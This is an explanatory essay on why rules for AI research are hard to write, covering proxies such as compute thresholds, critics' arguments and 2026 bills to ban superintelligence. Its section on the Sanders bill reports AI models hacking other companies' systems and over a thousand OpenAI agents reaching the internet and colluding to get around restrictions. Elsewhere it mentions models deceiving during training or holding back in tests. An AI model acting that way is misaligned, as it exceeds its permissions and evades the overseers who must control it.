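# Regulating AI research: why the rules are hard to write, and which precedents exist

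## What it means to regulate AI research

AI research is the work that produces new or more capable artificial intelligence systems. It begins with ideas and small tests. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, it ends in training runs that occupy large data centres for weeks or months. Few organisations can afford these runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, counted five to ten such firms in the United States and put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

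Most AI law so far governs what people may do with finished systems and what a company must do before selling one. A rule on research has to cover work that may not yet have a product or a customer. Many AI researchers doubt that anyone can write a workable rule of this kind, and judging whether they are right requires knowing what the rule would have to contain.

### Use, release and research

A law on use governs what people do with AI. Texas House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required businesses to write risk-management plans and impact assessments for AI systems that make decisions in areas such as hiring, lending or insurance. A law on release applies when a developer offers a model to outsiders. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "release gate", where regulators would review test results and could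 withhold permission until the company had run more tests or added safeguards. A law on research applies to how the model is made, even if nobody outside the company ever uses it.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, exempts research, and its recitals cite respect for "freedom of science". Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes the operative article, under which the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a system goes on the market or into service. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that "putting into service" includes supply for a company's own use, so the exemption may no longer cover a developer that uses a new model on its own projects.

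Whether the law should regulate AI models or their use depends on where one thinks the danger arises. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some of the most worrying risks, such as a model's tendency to deceive, would form during training, and that users could do little to detect or fix them. Rules on use also do not address the risk that someone steals a powerful training method from a careless developer. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* summarises, with some sympathy, the reply from critics of rules on models that constraining models holds back useful applications and prevents little harm. That argument is strongest for harms like loan discrimination, which happen when a bank uses a system, so a law on use can address them. It is much weaker for a model that helps build its own successor and never leaves the company.

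### What a government could see at each stage

Work on a new model usually goes from an idea to a small experiment, a large training run, use inside the company and then release. What outsiders can see of this work differs greatly from stage to stage.

A researcher who thinks of a better way to train a model may leave almost no trace of the idea beyond a note and a conversation with a colleague. LessWrong's page *Regulation and AI Risk* records McGinnis's 2010 argument that people can do AI research in a garage, whereas nuclear weapons need substantial infrastructure. It also gives Scherer's 2015 counterargument that large companies and governments do more and more of the work, which makes it easier to regulate. A government could order those companies to report or guard their important ideas, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators could describe the dangerous ones in advance, and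 warn that the description might give secrets away.

To find out whether the idea works, the researcher trains a miniature model on a modest number of chips. From outside the data centre, this looks like any other computing job. An official with access to the company's logs would see more but still have to work out what the job was for. Small runs also serve safety. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) advises developers to experiment on small versions of a planned model so that they can predict dangerous capabilities and avoid training them.

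A large training run is harder to hide than a small one because it takes more chips and more money. Developers measure the computation in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and Anderljung and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $100 million or more in computing power alone. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that governments can therefore use computing power to monitor AI development and enforce rules, though advances in hardware and software make this less effective over time. Companies that rent out chips could serve as a first line of detection, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). Without them, officials depend largely on what AI developers report about themselves.

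Once the company starts using the model internally, outsiders again see less evidence of it. Kwon and Casper describe internal versions that comply with any request, have access to company code and are allowed to launch training runs. Such a system has no customers to complain about it or journalists to test it. Internal use often has no clear start date either, because staff may gradually move from trying a model to relying on it. A regulator may need to know how capable the system is to establish that the law applies, but be able to demand that information only once the law applies.

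Outside evaluators can get access to an AI company's research, but on the company's terms. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders cannot see what happens inside these labs, and gives figures on how much of the research AI performs. METR, an outside evaluation group, studied the same question with a high degree of access in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and disclose the redactions. Kwon and Casper contrast this situation with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time.

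After a system is released, users report problems with it, and researchers, rivals and reporters examine it. By then it may be too late to withhold it. Anderljung and colleagues report that Meta gave researchers access to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and that within a week users had posted them on several websites. Thieves can also take a model before its release. A government can therefore observe the most during a large training run and at release, and the least when the idea is conceived and while the system is used internally. Rules tend to target the stages that governments can observe, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

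### Five questions for any rule

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper on why technology laws go wrong, discusses the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's comparison of two rules, "Speed Limit 55" and "drive safely". Some driving above 55 miles per hour is safe and some driving below it is dangerous, yet drivers can follow the speed limit and police can enforce it. Five questions show why, and how much a rule like "nobody may do dangerous AI research" leaves open.

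| Question | "Speed Limit 55" | "Nobody may do dangerous AI research" |
|---|---|---|
| Target: what does the rule aim to prevent? | Dangerous driving | Some harm from AI, of unstated kind and size |
| Trigger: which fact makes it apply? | A speed above 55 miles per hour | "Danger", with no measure |
| Detection: how does anyone notice a breach? | Radar, patrol cars | No method |
| Enforcer: who acts on it? | Police and traffic courts | Nobody in particular |
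| Effect: what has it changed? | Speeds and deaths, before and after | Impossible to tell without the other answers |

### Filling in the blanks

An inspector applying the sentence about AI research would struggle to interpret nearly every word. "Nobody" might cover a student with one chip, a foreign subsidiary or the government's own laboratories. "Do" might mean running an experiment, paying for it or publishing the result.

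Even the term "AI" is hard to define in law. LawAI, the institute behind the misspecification paper, gives an example from Nevada. In 2011, the state passed a law on driverless cars that defined artificial intelligence as the use of computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". Commentators noticed that ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance met the law's definition of an autonomous vehicle, and the legislature had to repeal the law and write another.

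Rules on AI research need to define the limits of "research". A model that writes code for its successor is both doing a job and taking part in development. California and New York have put duties on large developers that use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper found that neither state's law defines "extensively". It could refer to hours of use, the number of staff who depend on the model, or something else.

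The last term, "dangerous", is the hardest to define. Someone has to decide which harms count, how likely they must be and who judges. If the rule is meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous model, those decisions have to be made before the model exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if a finding of danger triggers regulation of a company, the company has a reason not to look for danger.

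Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers any person or firm that spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, on "covered artificial intelligence research and development". This includes work aimed at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above the level of typical human cognition. A court might still argue over "typical human cognition", but an auditor can check the spending against the accounts, and nobody has to prove danger. The wording determines only who falls under the law, and Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what those firms must do. Legislators have begun to propose specific requirements. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a California bill of December 2026 that would cap the share of computing power such a firm may spend on research.

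Early calls for regulation were seldom this specific. LessWrong describes several as "vague on the details". Yampolskiy and Fox proposed in 2012 that review boards, like those that oversee medical and social research at universities, should assess projects that might lead to artificial general intelligence. A board would provide an enforcer, but someone must still specify which projects need review and how to detect projects that avoid it.

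### Proxies and how they fail

The billion dollars is a proxy, something measurable that a rule uses in place of the danger it is meant to prevent. To show how a proxy can fail, *The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses an old example from legal philosophy, a sign that forbids vehicles in a park. If the purpose is to spare visitors diesel fumes, the sign forbids too much, since many vehicles burn no diesel. It forbids too little if the purpose is to stop loud music, since people can carry in a loudspeaker. The paper calls a rule misspecified when its proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose, and the cases it collects suggest that this happens often with new technology.

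The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act was too broad. It makes it an offence to obtain information by using a computer "without authorization", which, read literally, covers sharing a password with a partner or looking at social media at work. Prosecutors charged people for breaking a website's terms of service before courts interpreted the wording more narrowly. In the paper's summary, Congress had essentially prohibited "doing bad things with a computer". A ban on dangerous AI research would start with similarly broad wording.

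Overly precise rules can do as much damage. In 1992 Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes, so it wrote an elaborate royalty scheme for them and left out recordings kept on computer hard drives. An appeals court then held that the scheme didn't cover the Rio, an early MP3 player, and the law was obsolete within six years. Countries exploit such gaps too. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned putting nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth, and the Soviet Union developed a missile that came down before completing a full orbit.

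A proxy that fits when a rule is enacted can also become outdated. LawAI traces the history of American export limits on supercomputers, which officials defined by millions of theoretical operations per second. The threshold was 195 in 1991, and the Clinton administration raised it repeatedly as ordinary machines caught up, to 85,000 by the end of 2000. By then buyers could link unrestricted computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, yet the government kept this type of limit until 2006.

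People who know the measure will also work to satisfy it. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, observe that developers now organise whole production lines around public tests, and that metrics degrade under this pressure. A measure can also miss part of a model's development. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns skills including solving science problems and writing code. A limit based on loss alone would therefore not restrict reinforcement learning.

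Some laws don't use a proxy. The Sherman Act declares contracts in restraint of trade illegal, and American courts have had more than a century of cases to work out what that means. A ban on dangerous AI research would have no such case law when it took effect. For rules that do need a proxy, the misspecification paper recommends stating the purpose in the text, so that courts can use it to interpret the rule, and regularly reviewing whether the proxy still fits. LawAI admits that American agencies often treat such reviews as a formality.

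### The 2023 search for a definition

Anderljung and colleagues, twenty-four authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, universities, policy institutes and elsewhere, wanted to regulate frontier AI, which they defined as highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They conceded that this definition was too imprecise for a statute and used an appendix to look for a better one.

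A legal definition should cover neither too much nor too little. People, including non-experts, should be able to tell clearly and easily whether it applies to a case, and it should remain workable as technology advances. If a law regulates development, developers must also be able to tell before training whether a planned model is covered. Because a model can't be tested before it exists, this requirement favors definitions based on inputs such as data, algorithms and computing power.

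Each candidate had a flaw. An expert regulator could maintain a list of dangerous capabilities, but developers could not tell from it which training runs would produce them, and regulators might keep lengthening it. Drafters could refer to models trained on "broad" data, but "broad" is hard to define. They could exempt any model expected to perform worse than one already shown to be safe, which would narrow the law as knowledge grew. But a new algorithm or a better dataset can make the model that seems weaker the more dangerous of the two.

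A threshold of, say, 10^26 FLOP was the clearest option. It is simple and objective, developers can calculate it in advance, and those who can afford such a run can afford to comply. But better methods extract more capability from the same computation, so the paper suggested a threshold that would fall by formula, much as other laws adjust sums of money for inflation. The forum user backslashN (2026) has since drawn attention, in *backslashN's Shortform*, to Anthropic's disclosure that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, which means a fixed threshold at that level would miss most of them.

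The appendix concludes that "none of the approaches we describe here seem fully satisfying", though its authors remained optimistic that a precise definition was possible. Some of them preferred to define the regulated activity by its aim, as development that seeks new and broad capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording is similar but adds a spending test.

### Before harm or after it

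The law can restrict risky conduct before anyone is hurt, as speed limits do, or provide a remedy only after harm occurs, as negligence law does. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, combined the two approaches. It would have required developers to submit safety plans in advance and allowed the attorney general to seek damages if a breach of their duties led to mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

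Acting only after harm occurs makes the rules much easier to write, because the harm itself shows what was dangerous. It also lets legislators wait until they understand the technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes the common belief that fast technical change requires equally fast lawmaking. The argument against waiting is the size of the possible harm. Anderljung and colleagues would regulate development only for models that could do damage too serious for later remedies to be sufficient. Damages cannot undo a pandemic, and a company can pay no more than it has. Anyone who thinks such harms are likely enough to matter has to accept rules that act early and rely on proxies, because nothing else can be measured before the harm occurs.

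Some duties are meant mainly to inform regulators. Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers register and report so that regulators could follow their work, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think gathering evidence about risk is perhaps the main task of regulation for now. Kwon and Casper note that a duty to report incidents applies only after something has gone wrong, so the regulator learns of the accident without having seen the work that led to it.

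## The argument that no workable rule can be written

Sceptics about regulating AI research make two claims. The weaker one is that nobody has yet written a rule that would work, and failed drafts are enough to support it. The stronger one is that nobody can write such a rule. To defend the stronger claim, a critic has to identify something about AI research that would make any rule unworkable, however it was worded.

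*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) is a thorough attempt to show that no workable rule can be written for the research and large-scale training that produce more capable models. Steven Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution and former under secretary for science at the US energy department, accepts rules on how employers, lenders, doctors and police use AI. He thinks such rules are feasible and that governments are already writing them. In his view, people who treat "regulate AI" as a single project rely on the plausibility of rules on use to support rules on development.

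The sceptics' case has six premises. Few sceptics hold all of them, and someone who accepts one or two may still want rules of some kind.

### Nobody can tell in advance which research is dangerous

Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Koonin says the core problem for regulators is that frontier systems do things their builders do not fully understand. An anonymous computational neuroscientist went further in *Interview with cvgig* (2022), saying "we don't understand what these algorithms are doing at all". An official reviewing a research plan before the work starts is unlikely to foresee more than the people who wrote it.

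Past alarms give the sceptics some support. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, late 2023) compares the AI debate with the 2010 panic over synthetic biology. A company head had announced the first life form "out of a computer", Congress held a hearing, and commentators feared that amateurs would build viruses at home. A later study found that most hobbyists were still learning the basics.

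Guha and colleagues were also cautious about a 2023 exercise at MIT, in which students without scientific training asked chatbots for help causing a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four pathogens and named DNA suppliers that were unlikely to screen orders. Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers on Wikipedia, and suggested that controls on laboratories and suppliers might work better than controls on language models. Their comparison covered only the models of 2023. It shows that experts can misjudge a danger, but it doesn't show that nobody can foresee one.

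A rule can cover every project above a certain size and require the same precautions from all of them, as a speed limit does, without having to pick out the dangerous ones. Uncertainty about what a large training run will produce is then a reason for the precautions. This answers the objection for large runs, although it burdens many harmless ones. It does little about dangerous ideas that a researcher can test cheaply, and the sceptics are probably right that no workable rule can be written for those.

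### Any definition will be too wide, too narrow or soon out of date

In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. That year *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings, listed what the moratorium would have to define, including the size at which it applied, how size would be measured, and who would measure it. It also asked whether the moratorium would cover new methods that make powerful AI possible with less training. If it did not, researchers could improve those methods until a permitted training run could match a forbidden one, but covering them would require the law to describe methods that nobody has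 thought of yet.

Guha and colleagues add that legislators who all support "trustworthy" AI may disagree once a draft spells out what it means. They may find that protecting people's privacy can conflict with reducing discrimination by algorithms, and that requiring explanations of a system's predictions may make the system less accurate.

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the sample definition based on research spending, called himself "a regulation sceptic and techno-optimist" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. His main worry was that society would lock itself into "some suboptimal dynamic". Expiry dates, scheduled reviews and thresholds that move by formula each partly address this worry by making bad rules less likely to last.

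No definition fits its purpose perfectly, so the important questions are how large the errors are and how quickly someone corrects them. The United States kept its supercomputer limits long after they were outdated, which is discouraging. Errors are also more serious in a criminal law, because people have to know beforehand what could send them to prison.

### A breach leaves no visible trace

Koonin arranges dangerous technologies by how easily outsiders can detect them, and nuclear weapons are among the easiest. They require enrichment plants, reactors and test sites, which satellites, seismic stations and air samples can reveal. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect nuclear facilities and count nuclear material, although Iraq, North Korea and Libya all evaded it for a time.

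Biological weapons fall in the middle. A single laboratory may be able to make them, but DNA suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences, large trials need human or animal subjects, and a government would leave evidence if it vaccinated its own population before an attack.

Koonin treats AI as the hardest case to regulate, because a data centre that trains a language model differs from one that forecasts the weather "only in degree, not in kind", and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. His example is somebody training a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on rented machines with "a credit card and a cloud account". He adds that AI is also weakening controls on biology, because it can help design sequences that screening databases might not recognise.

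Brookings had reached a similar conclusion about the 2023 moratorium. The government would not raid companies as it had raided bars during Prohibition, so it would have to ask companies and universities to certify that they were complying. It would have no easy way to list who had to certify. Brookings thought a breach would be nearly impossible to detect unless a whistleblower came forward.

Koonin's example is a poor guide to frontier AI development. Companies were already publishing models with 70 billion parameters in 2023. The training runs that worry most advocates of regulation cost far more than a credit card allows, and only a handful of American firms can pay for them. Koonin himself lists the concentration of frontier development "in a small number of private companies" among the legitimate reasons for public concern, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that a bedroom can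 be a laboratory.

The owner of a rented cluster also knows the customer and the size of the bill. A run that occupies a large data centre for months involves many employees, and any of them could become a whistleblower, a case Brookings treats as an exception.

Koonin's argument that the necessary knowledge is public has also weakened. The basic methods are in the open literature, but Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment because it could have helped competitors. The premise is therefore strong for small experiments and copied models but weak for the largest training runs. The line between them depends on how small a cluster inspectors can find, and it will shift as better methods let smaller clusters do more.

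### Agencies lack the knowledge and the speed

Guha and colleagues ask whether engineers know how to do what a proposal requires, and whether a government body could run it. Experts disagree, for instance, about whether developers can reliably watermark AI-written text. And in 2023 no American agency was well placed to audit AI systems or had the resources to do it. Private auditors could do the work, but someone would have to ensure that they were independent and accurate.

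Brookings also found that no federal or state body had clear authority to order a moratorium on training, and it expected an immediate court challenge, partly on free-speech grounds.

Legislators have acknowledged the problem of speed. In a clip replayed on the podcast Technically Optimistic, Congressman Ted Lieu said, "I'm not even sure we would know what we're regulating at this point."

Changes of government make it harder to build expertise. Koonin writes that the Biden administration told federal agencies in 2023 to develop standards for AI, and that the Trump administration rescinded that order in January 2025. In June 2026 President Trump issued an order setting up a voluntary arrangement under which laboratories can share models with federal evaluators. Under its terms, the order cannot be read as authority for compulsory licences.

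Most of these are shortages, which a government can remedy by hiring people and passing laws. They matter more for some rules than others. Checking a firm's research spending takes an accountant, while judging whether a model will deceive its users takes specialists whom AI companies also want to employ. Guha and colleagues recommend that policymakers concentrate on learning about new risks, for example through reports of harmful incidents, and look for ways to oversee private auditors. They advise against creating a new super-agency.

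A regulator can use a larger budget to hire more staff, but speeding up its work is harder. If AI systems take over more of the research, the delay between a new capability appearing and officials understanding it could grow regardless of the budget.

### The work will move to other countries

A national rule has no force abroad. Brookings warned that under an American moratorium, foreign governments and companies would be free to continue, and the United States would lose know-how and jobs.

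Koonin calls the international version of this the self-interest problem and compares it with climate policy. Governments made agreements at Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris, but some later withdrew, quietly revised their targets or reported compliance while emissions rose. The costs of cutting emissions fell immediately on identifiable people, while the benefits were distant and shared with countries that did nothing.

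AI gives states another reason to cheat, because it helps with intelligence, cyber operations and military planning. Koonin also expects an agreement to bind the wrong countries, because democracies with open research would comply publicly while authoritarian states could ignore the rules in secret.

However, Koonin's own account of the history gives some grounds for hope. He says nuclear non-proliferation slowed the spread of weapons, and worked where the United States and its allies kept up pressure on particular states. Slowing others down may be enough for people who want a rule to gain time for safety research.

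States' temptation to cheat also depends on what they expect to win. Koonin assumes that the country with the most capable AI gains power over its rivals. But a government that feared losing control of such a system would have a selfish reason to hold back, if it could check that its rivals were doing the same. In a Hoover paper that Koonin discusses beside his own, the historian Niall Ferguson thinks the danger of the race justifies a rapid détente between the United States and China, built on AI arms control. In a third Hoover paper, Philip Zelikow, Eric Schmidt and colleagues doubt that past arms control is a good model and propose a defensive coalition. All three papers treat the danger as grave, but they differ over whether rivals would restrain themselves because of it.

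Until then, a country that hosts the leading companies can slow the most advanced AI research by acting alone, but it loses some of its lead each time.

### The benefits are too broad for restraint to last

Koonin argues that a limit on AI development would be harder to sustain politically than limits on nuclear weapons, which have one main use and which few voters would miss. AI is already helping people find drugs, read medical scans, forecast the weather and write software. He therefore expects oncologists, farmers, teachers and patients to oppose a limit, and he thinks no administration could hold out against them indefinitely. He acknowledges the public anger about AI in the United States but thinks it concerns energy use, hiring, policing and the media, not whether American companies should build better models.

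Brookings argued in 2023 that a six-month moratorium would delay AI's benefits in areas such as education and access to legal services. It also predicted that people would disagree at the end of the six months about whether to extend, lift or replace the moratorium, and that companies would be unable to plan their hiring or investment in the meantime.

Koonin's comparison leaves out nuclear power, which has large benefits and strict rules. Governments also restrict medicines and aircraft, although nearly everyone gains from them. Broad benefits evidently do not prevent lasting restrictions on how companies develop and sell a technology, though they may well prevent a lasting ban.

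A limit on the next generation of models would also leave the present generation in use. How much a delay would postpone AI's benefits depends on what limits them now. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change limits AI's effects more than the speed of technical progress does. In medicine, AI may well accelerate drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They do not argue for limiting research on these grounds. But if they are right, a pause in capabilities would delay fewer cures than Koonin and Brookings suppose, because many candidate drugs would be waiting for trials anyway.

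### What AI researchers say

AI researchers have seldom been asked directly about regulation. In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 of them about the future of the field and its risks. According to *Interviews*, the project's results page, Gates selected 92 at random from submissions to two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and found five through recommendations. By Gates's rough estimate, usually fewer than 5% of the conference researchers replied to the invitation, so the sample leans towards people willing to talk.

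*Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) describes eleven paid video interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, conducted alongside a larger academic study of 86 researchers. Five of the interviewees were mostly senior researchers whose opinions on safety seemed particularly useful.

Three quarters of the 97 researchers interviewed expected very general AI to arrive eventually. They were split on whether such systems would be hard to align with human intentions, and some who doubted it said that developers would test the systems and catch problems before release. None of the main findings concerns regulation, so the interviews cannot show how many researchers think it is unworkable. Regulation never came up in the conversation with the anonymous neuroscientist, who did think that people who understand the algorithms have "in some sense a duty to stand up" to problems that arise.

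In *Interview with David Duvenaud*, Gates (2022) asked Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, whether policymakers or the media should be doing anything at that moment. Duvenaud had spent hundreds of hours thinking about advanced AI and took its dangers seriously, but he answered, "I don't really think so." He repeated somebody else's question about what people should have done in 1939 to prepare for nuclear weapons, and said, "There's no concrete actions that I can think to take right now."

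Elsewhere in the interview, Duvenaud worried that governments were heading for a permanent dictatorship like North Korea's, and that AI would make control easier. Anyone with that fear has a reason to distrust a powerful AI regulator, even if its rules would work. The interview took place in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and reflects what one well-informed researcher could think of at the time.

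Two of the best-known critics object instead to regulating AI development itself. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, opposed California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, arguing that lawmakers should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and whose maker cannot guarantee that every buyer will use it safely. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in October 2023 that regulating AI research and development was counterproductive. He considered talk of existential risk premature until someone could design a system that learned as well as a cat.

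LeCun's reason depended on how capable AI was in 2023, so it weakens as systems improve. Ng's comparison fits poorly when a company uses one model to build the next, because the developer is then also the user.

Other researchers want to pause research. Stephen Casper, whose work with Kwon on the internal use of AI exposed gaps in several laws, told the podcast host Liron Shapira that he supports a pause.

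### Koonin's alternative

The simplest form of regulation would require a model to pass safety tests before release. Koonin rejects this in one sentence, arguing that the risks are too varied, the model has too many possible uses, and the technology changes too fast. These are good reasons to expect tests to miss something, but they do not show that tests would be useless. Koonin himself wants laboratories to record the results of safety evaluations and of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

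Koonin has more respect for a recent proposal to supervise AI laboratories as examiners supervise banks. Examiners stay in continuous contact with a bank, see confidential information and can demand changes before a problem becomes a crisis. But he objects that supervisors would have less leverage over laboratories. A bank has to cooperate because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. A laboratory that disliked its supervisor could move abroad, spread its work across several places or publish its models openly. An American supervisor would also have no authority over foreign developers.

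Frontier laboratories are more tied to their location than the comparison suggests. A laboratory can send a finished model abroad in minutes, but to train the next one it needs chips, electricity, data centres and staff, which are much harder to move. Publishing a model for free would also give away the product that pays for these resources. Koonin is right that this dependence is weaker than a bank's, because a laboratory doesn't need a charter and so no supervisor can close it by withdrawing one.

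Koonin wants governments to admit that they cannot prevent capable AI, and to influence who builds it and how well society can withstand its misuse. American laboratories would have to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety evaluations and incidents, and let a government body inspect them under confidentiality rules. The government would protect infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks and help secure model weights from theft. It would also try to keep the United States at the frontier of AI, because Koonin prefers developers who answer to courts, critics and voters.

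He would confine international agreements to narrow uses with severe harms and few benefits, such as the design of biological or chemical weapons, attacks on nuclear command systems, and lethal weapons that operate without meaningful human control. He models this on the screening of DNA orders. He would also spend public money on interpretability research, in which researchers try to work out what a neural network has learned and what it will do in unfamiliar conditions. Progress there would make later oversight easier and weaken his premise that nobody can see what a developer has built.

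### Adapting society to AI

In an essay announcing a new research organisation, Kapoor and colleagues sort responses to AI by whether people take its transformative potential seriously and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a new capability and its effects on society. They say many AI executives see the potential but ignore the obstacles. They put some of the industry's fiercest critics in the same group, because those critics concentrate on slowing capabilities. Other people see the obstacles and want to keep institutions as they are. Kapoor and colleagues aim for the neglected combination of taking both seriously, and want institutions to change so that society can use AI and withstand its dangers.

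The position grew out of *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the view of it as a separate, superintelligent species. In the 2026 essay, they and Bommasani expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want defences that still work when many people have such models, and they call resilience the most neglected of these defences. They agree that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

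They also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. Their project CRUX gives AI agents long, messy tasks, including open-ended AI research. In its first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote, and the group plans to repeat the exercise with newer models. Regulators could use such tests as an early warning, though the essay does not propose a rule based on them.

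Resilience is most useful against harms that spread gradually through society as more people adopt AI or misuse it. It protects less well if the first serious accident happens inside a laboratory, where slow adoption by hospitals and law firms makes no difference. Kapoor and colleagues disagree with many advocates of rules on research more about how likely such an accident is than about legal drafting.

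### How much each critic rules out

| Critic | Claim about rules on AI research | What the critic would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Koonin | Strong, for rules meant to hold back AI worldwide | Duties to keep records and disclose them to government; narrow treaties |
| Brookings | Strong, for a national moratorium on large training runs | Decisions by individual companies and universities to pause |
| Guha and colleagues | Weak | Incident reports and oversight of private auditors |
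| Ball | Weak | Rules for firms that spend the most on AI research |
| Duvenaud | Weak, as of 2022 | No concrete policy |
| Ng and LeCun | Neither: they think such rules are harmful | Rules on applications |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Neither: they would put other defences first | Reformed institutions and greater resilience |

None of these critics shows that every possible rule on AI research must fail, and Koonin proposes one. He would require "frontier" laboratories to keep records while they are still developing a model, though he warns in a footnote that such requirements often turn into bureaucratic mazes. He does not say which laboratories count as "frontier", which government body would read the records, or what would happen to a laboratory that withheld them.

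## Bills to ban superintelligence and self-improving AI

In September 2026 American legislators proposed two bans backed by criminal penalties. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want to outlaw superintelligence, and Representative Ro Khanna of California wants to outlaw AI that improves itself. Britain also has a bill against superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the British and American bills to fears that increasingly powerful systems will escape human control.

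### The Sanders bill

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, gives recent accidents as the reason. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged that their models had hacked into other companies' systems. At OpenAI, more than 1,000 AI agents had found a way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this, which suggests that a ban would be hard to police.

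The sponsors say they are holding the companies to their own commitments. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development if their systems became too advanced for them to operate safely, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023.

The Sanders bill would ban any AI system that meets either of its two definitions of superintelligence, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The first covers systems that outperform people in most fields or at most cognitive tasks. The second covers systems that could devise and execute a plan to destroy or disempower humanity.

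An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold. It would have banned systems whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. That wording might have banned existing chatbots, which already match an ordinary person at a broad range of written tasks.

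The newer wording still leaves unclear which people a model should be compared with. A model could beat the average adult at most school subjects and still lose to a specialist in each. The result also depends on how one divides cognitive work into tasks, since a list of fifty written exams would favour the model but fifty household problems might not. A regulator could publish an official list of tasks with human scores, but developers would then know which tasks their model has to fail to avoid the ban.

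The definition based on disempowering humanity would also be hard to apply, because no safe test can confirm that a system is able to overthrow governments. The definition refers to what a system could do, so prosecutors would not have to wait for an attempt. But if a model fails in a simulation, the simulation may have been poor or the model may have held back. A court would have to choose between experts who disagree about a hypothetical event. The September summary made this harder by counting "undermining the U.S. government" as disempowerment, which could be read broadly enough to include propaganda.

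The clearest part of the bill is a temporary pause on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, because a developer can calculate that figure before training starts. At the prices Anderljung and colleagues assumed in 2023, such a run would cost around $10 million in computing power, so the pause would affect more than the handful of companies at the frontier. It would also probably cover many of the models that a 10^26 threshold would miss.

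The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Opponents of an agency often try to weaken it by leaving its posts empty. Under this bill, empty posts would prolong the pause, so AI companies would have a reason to lobby for them to be filled. But a president who wanted the pause to last could leave a few posts open, and courts would have to decide what counts as fully staffed.

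Afterwards, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that firms would have to submit plans before developing AI and get final approval before deploying it publicly. The charter requirement would give the department the kind of leverage that Koonin thought supervisors of AI laboratories would lack.

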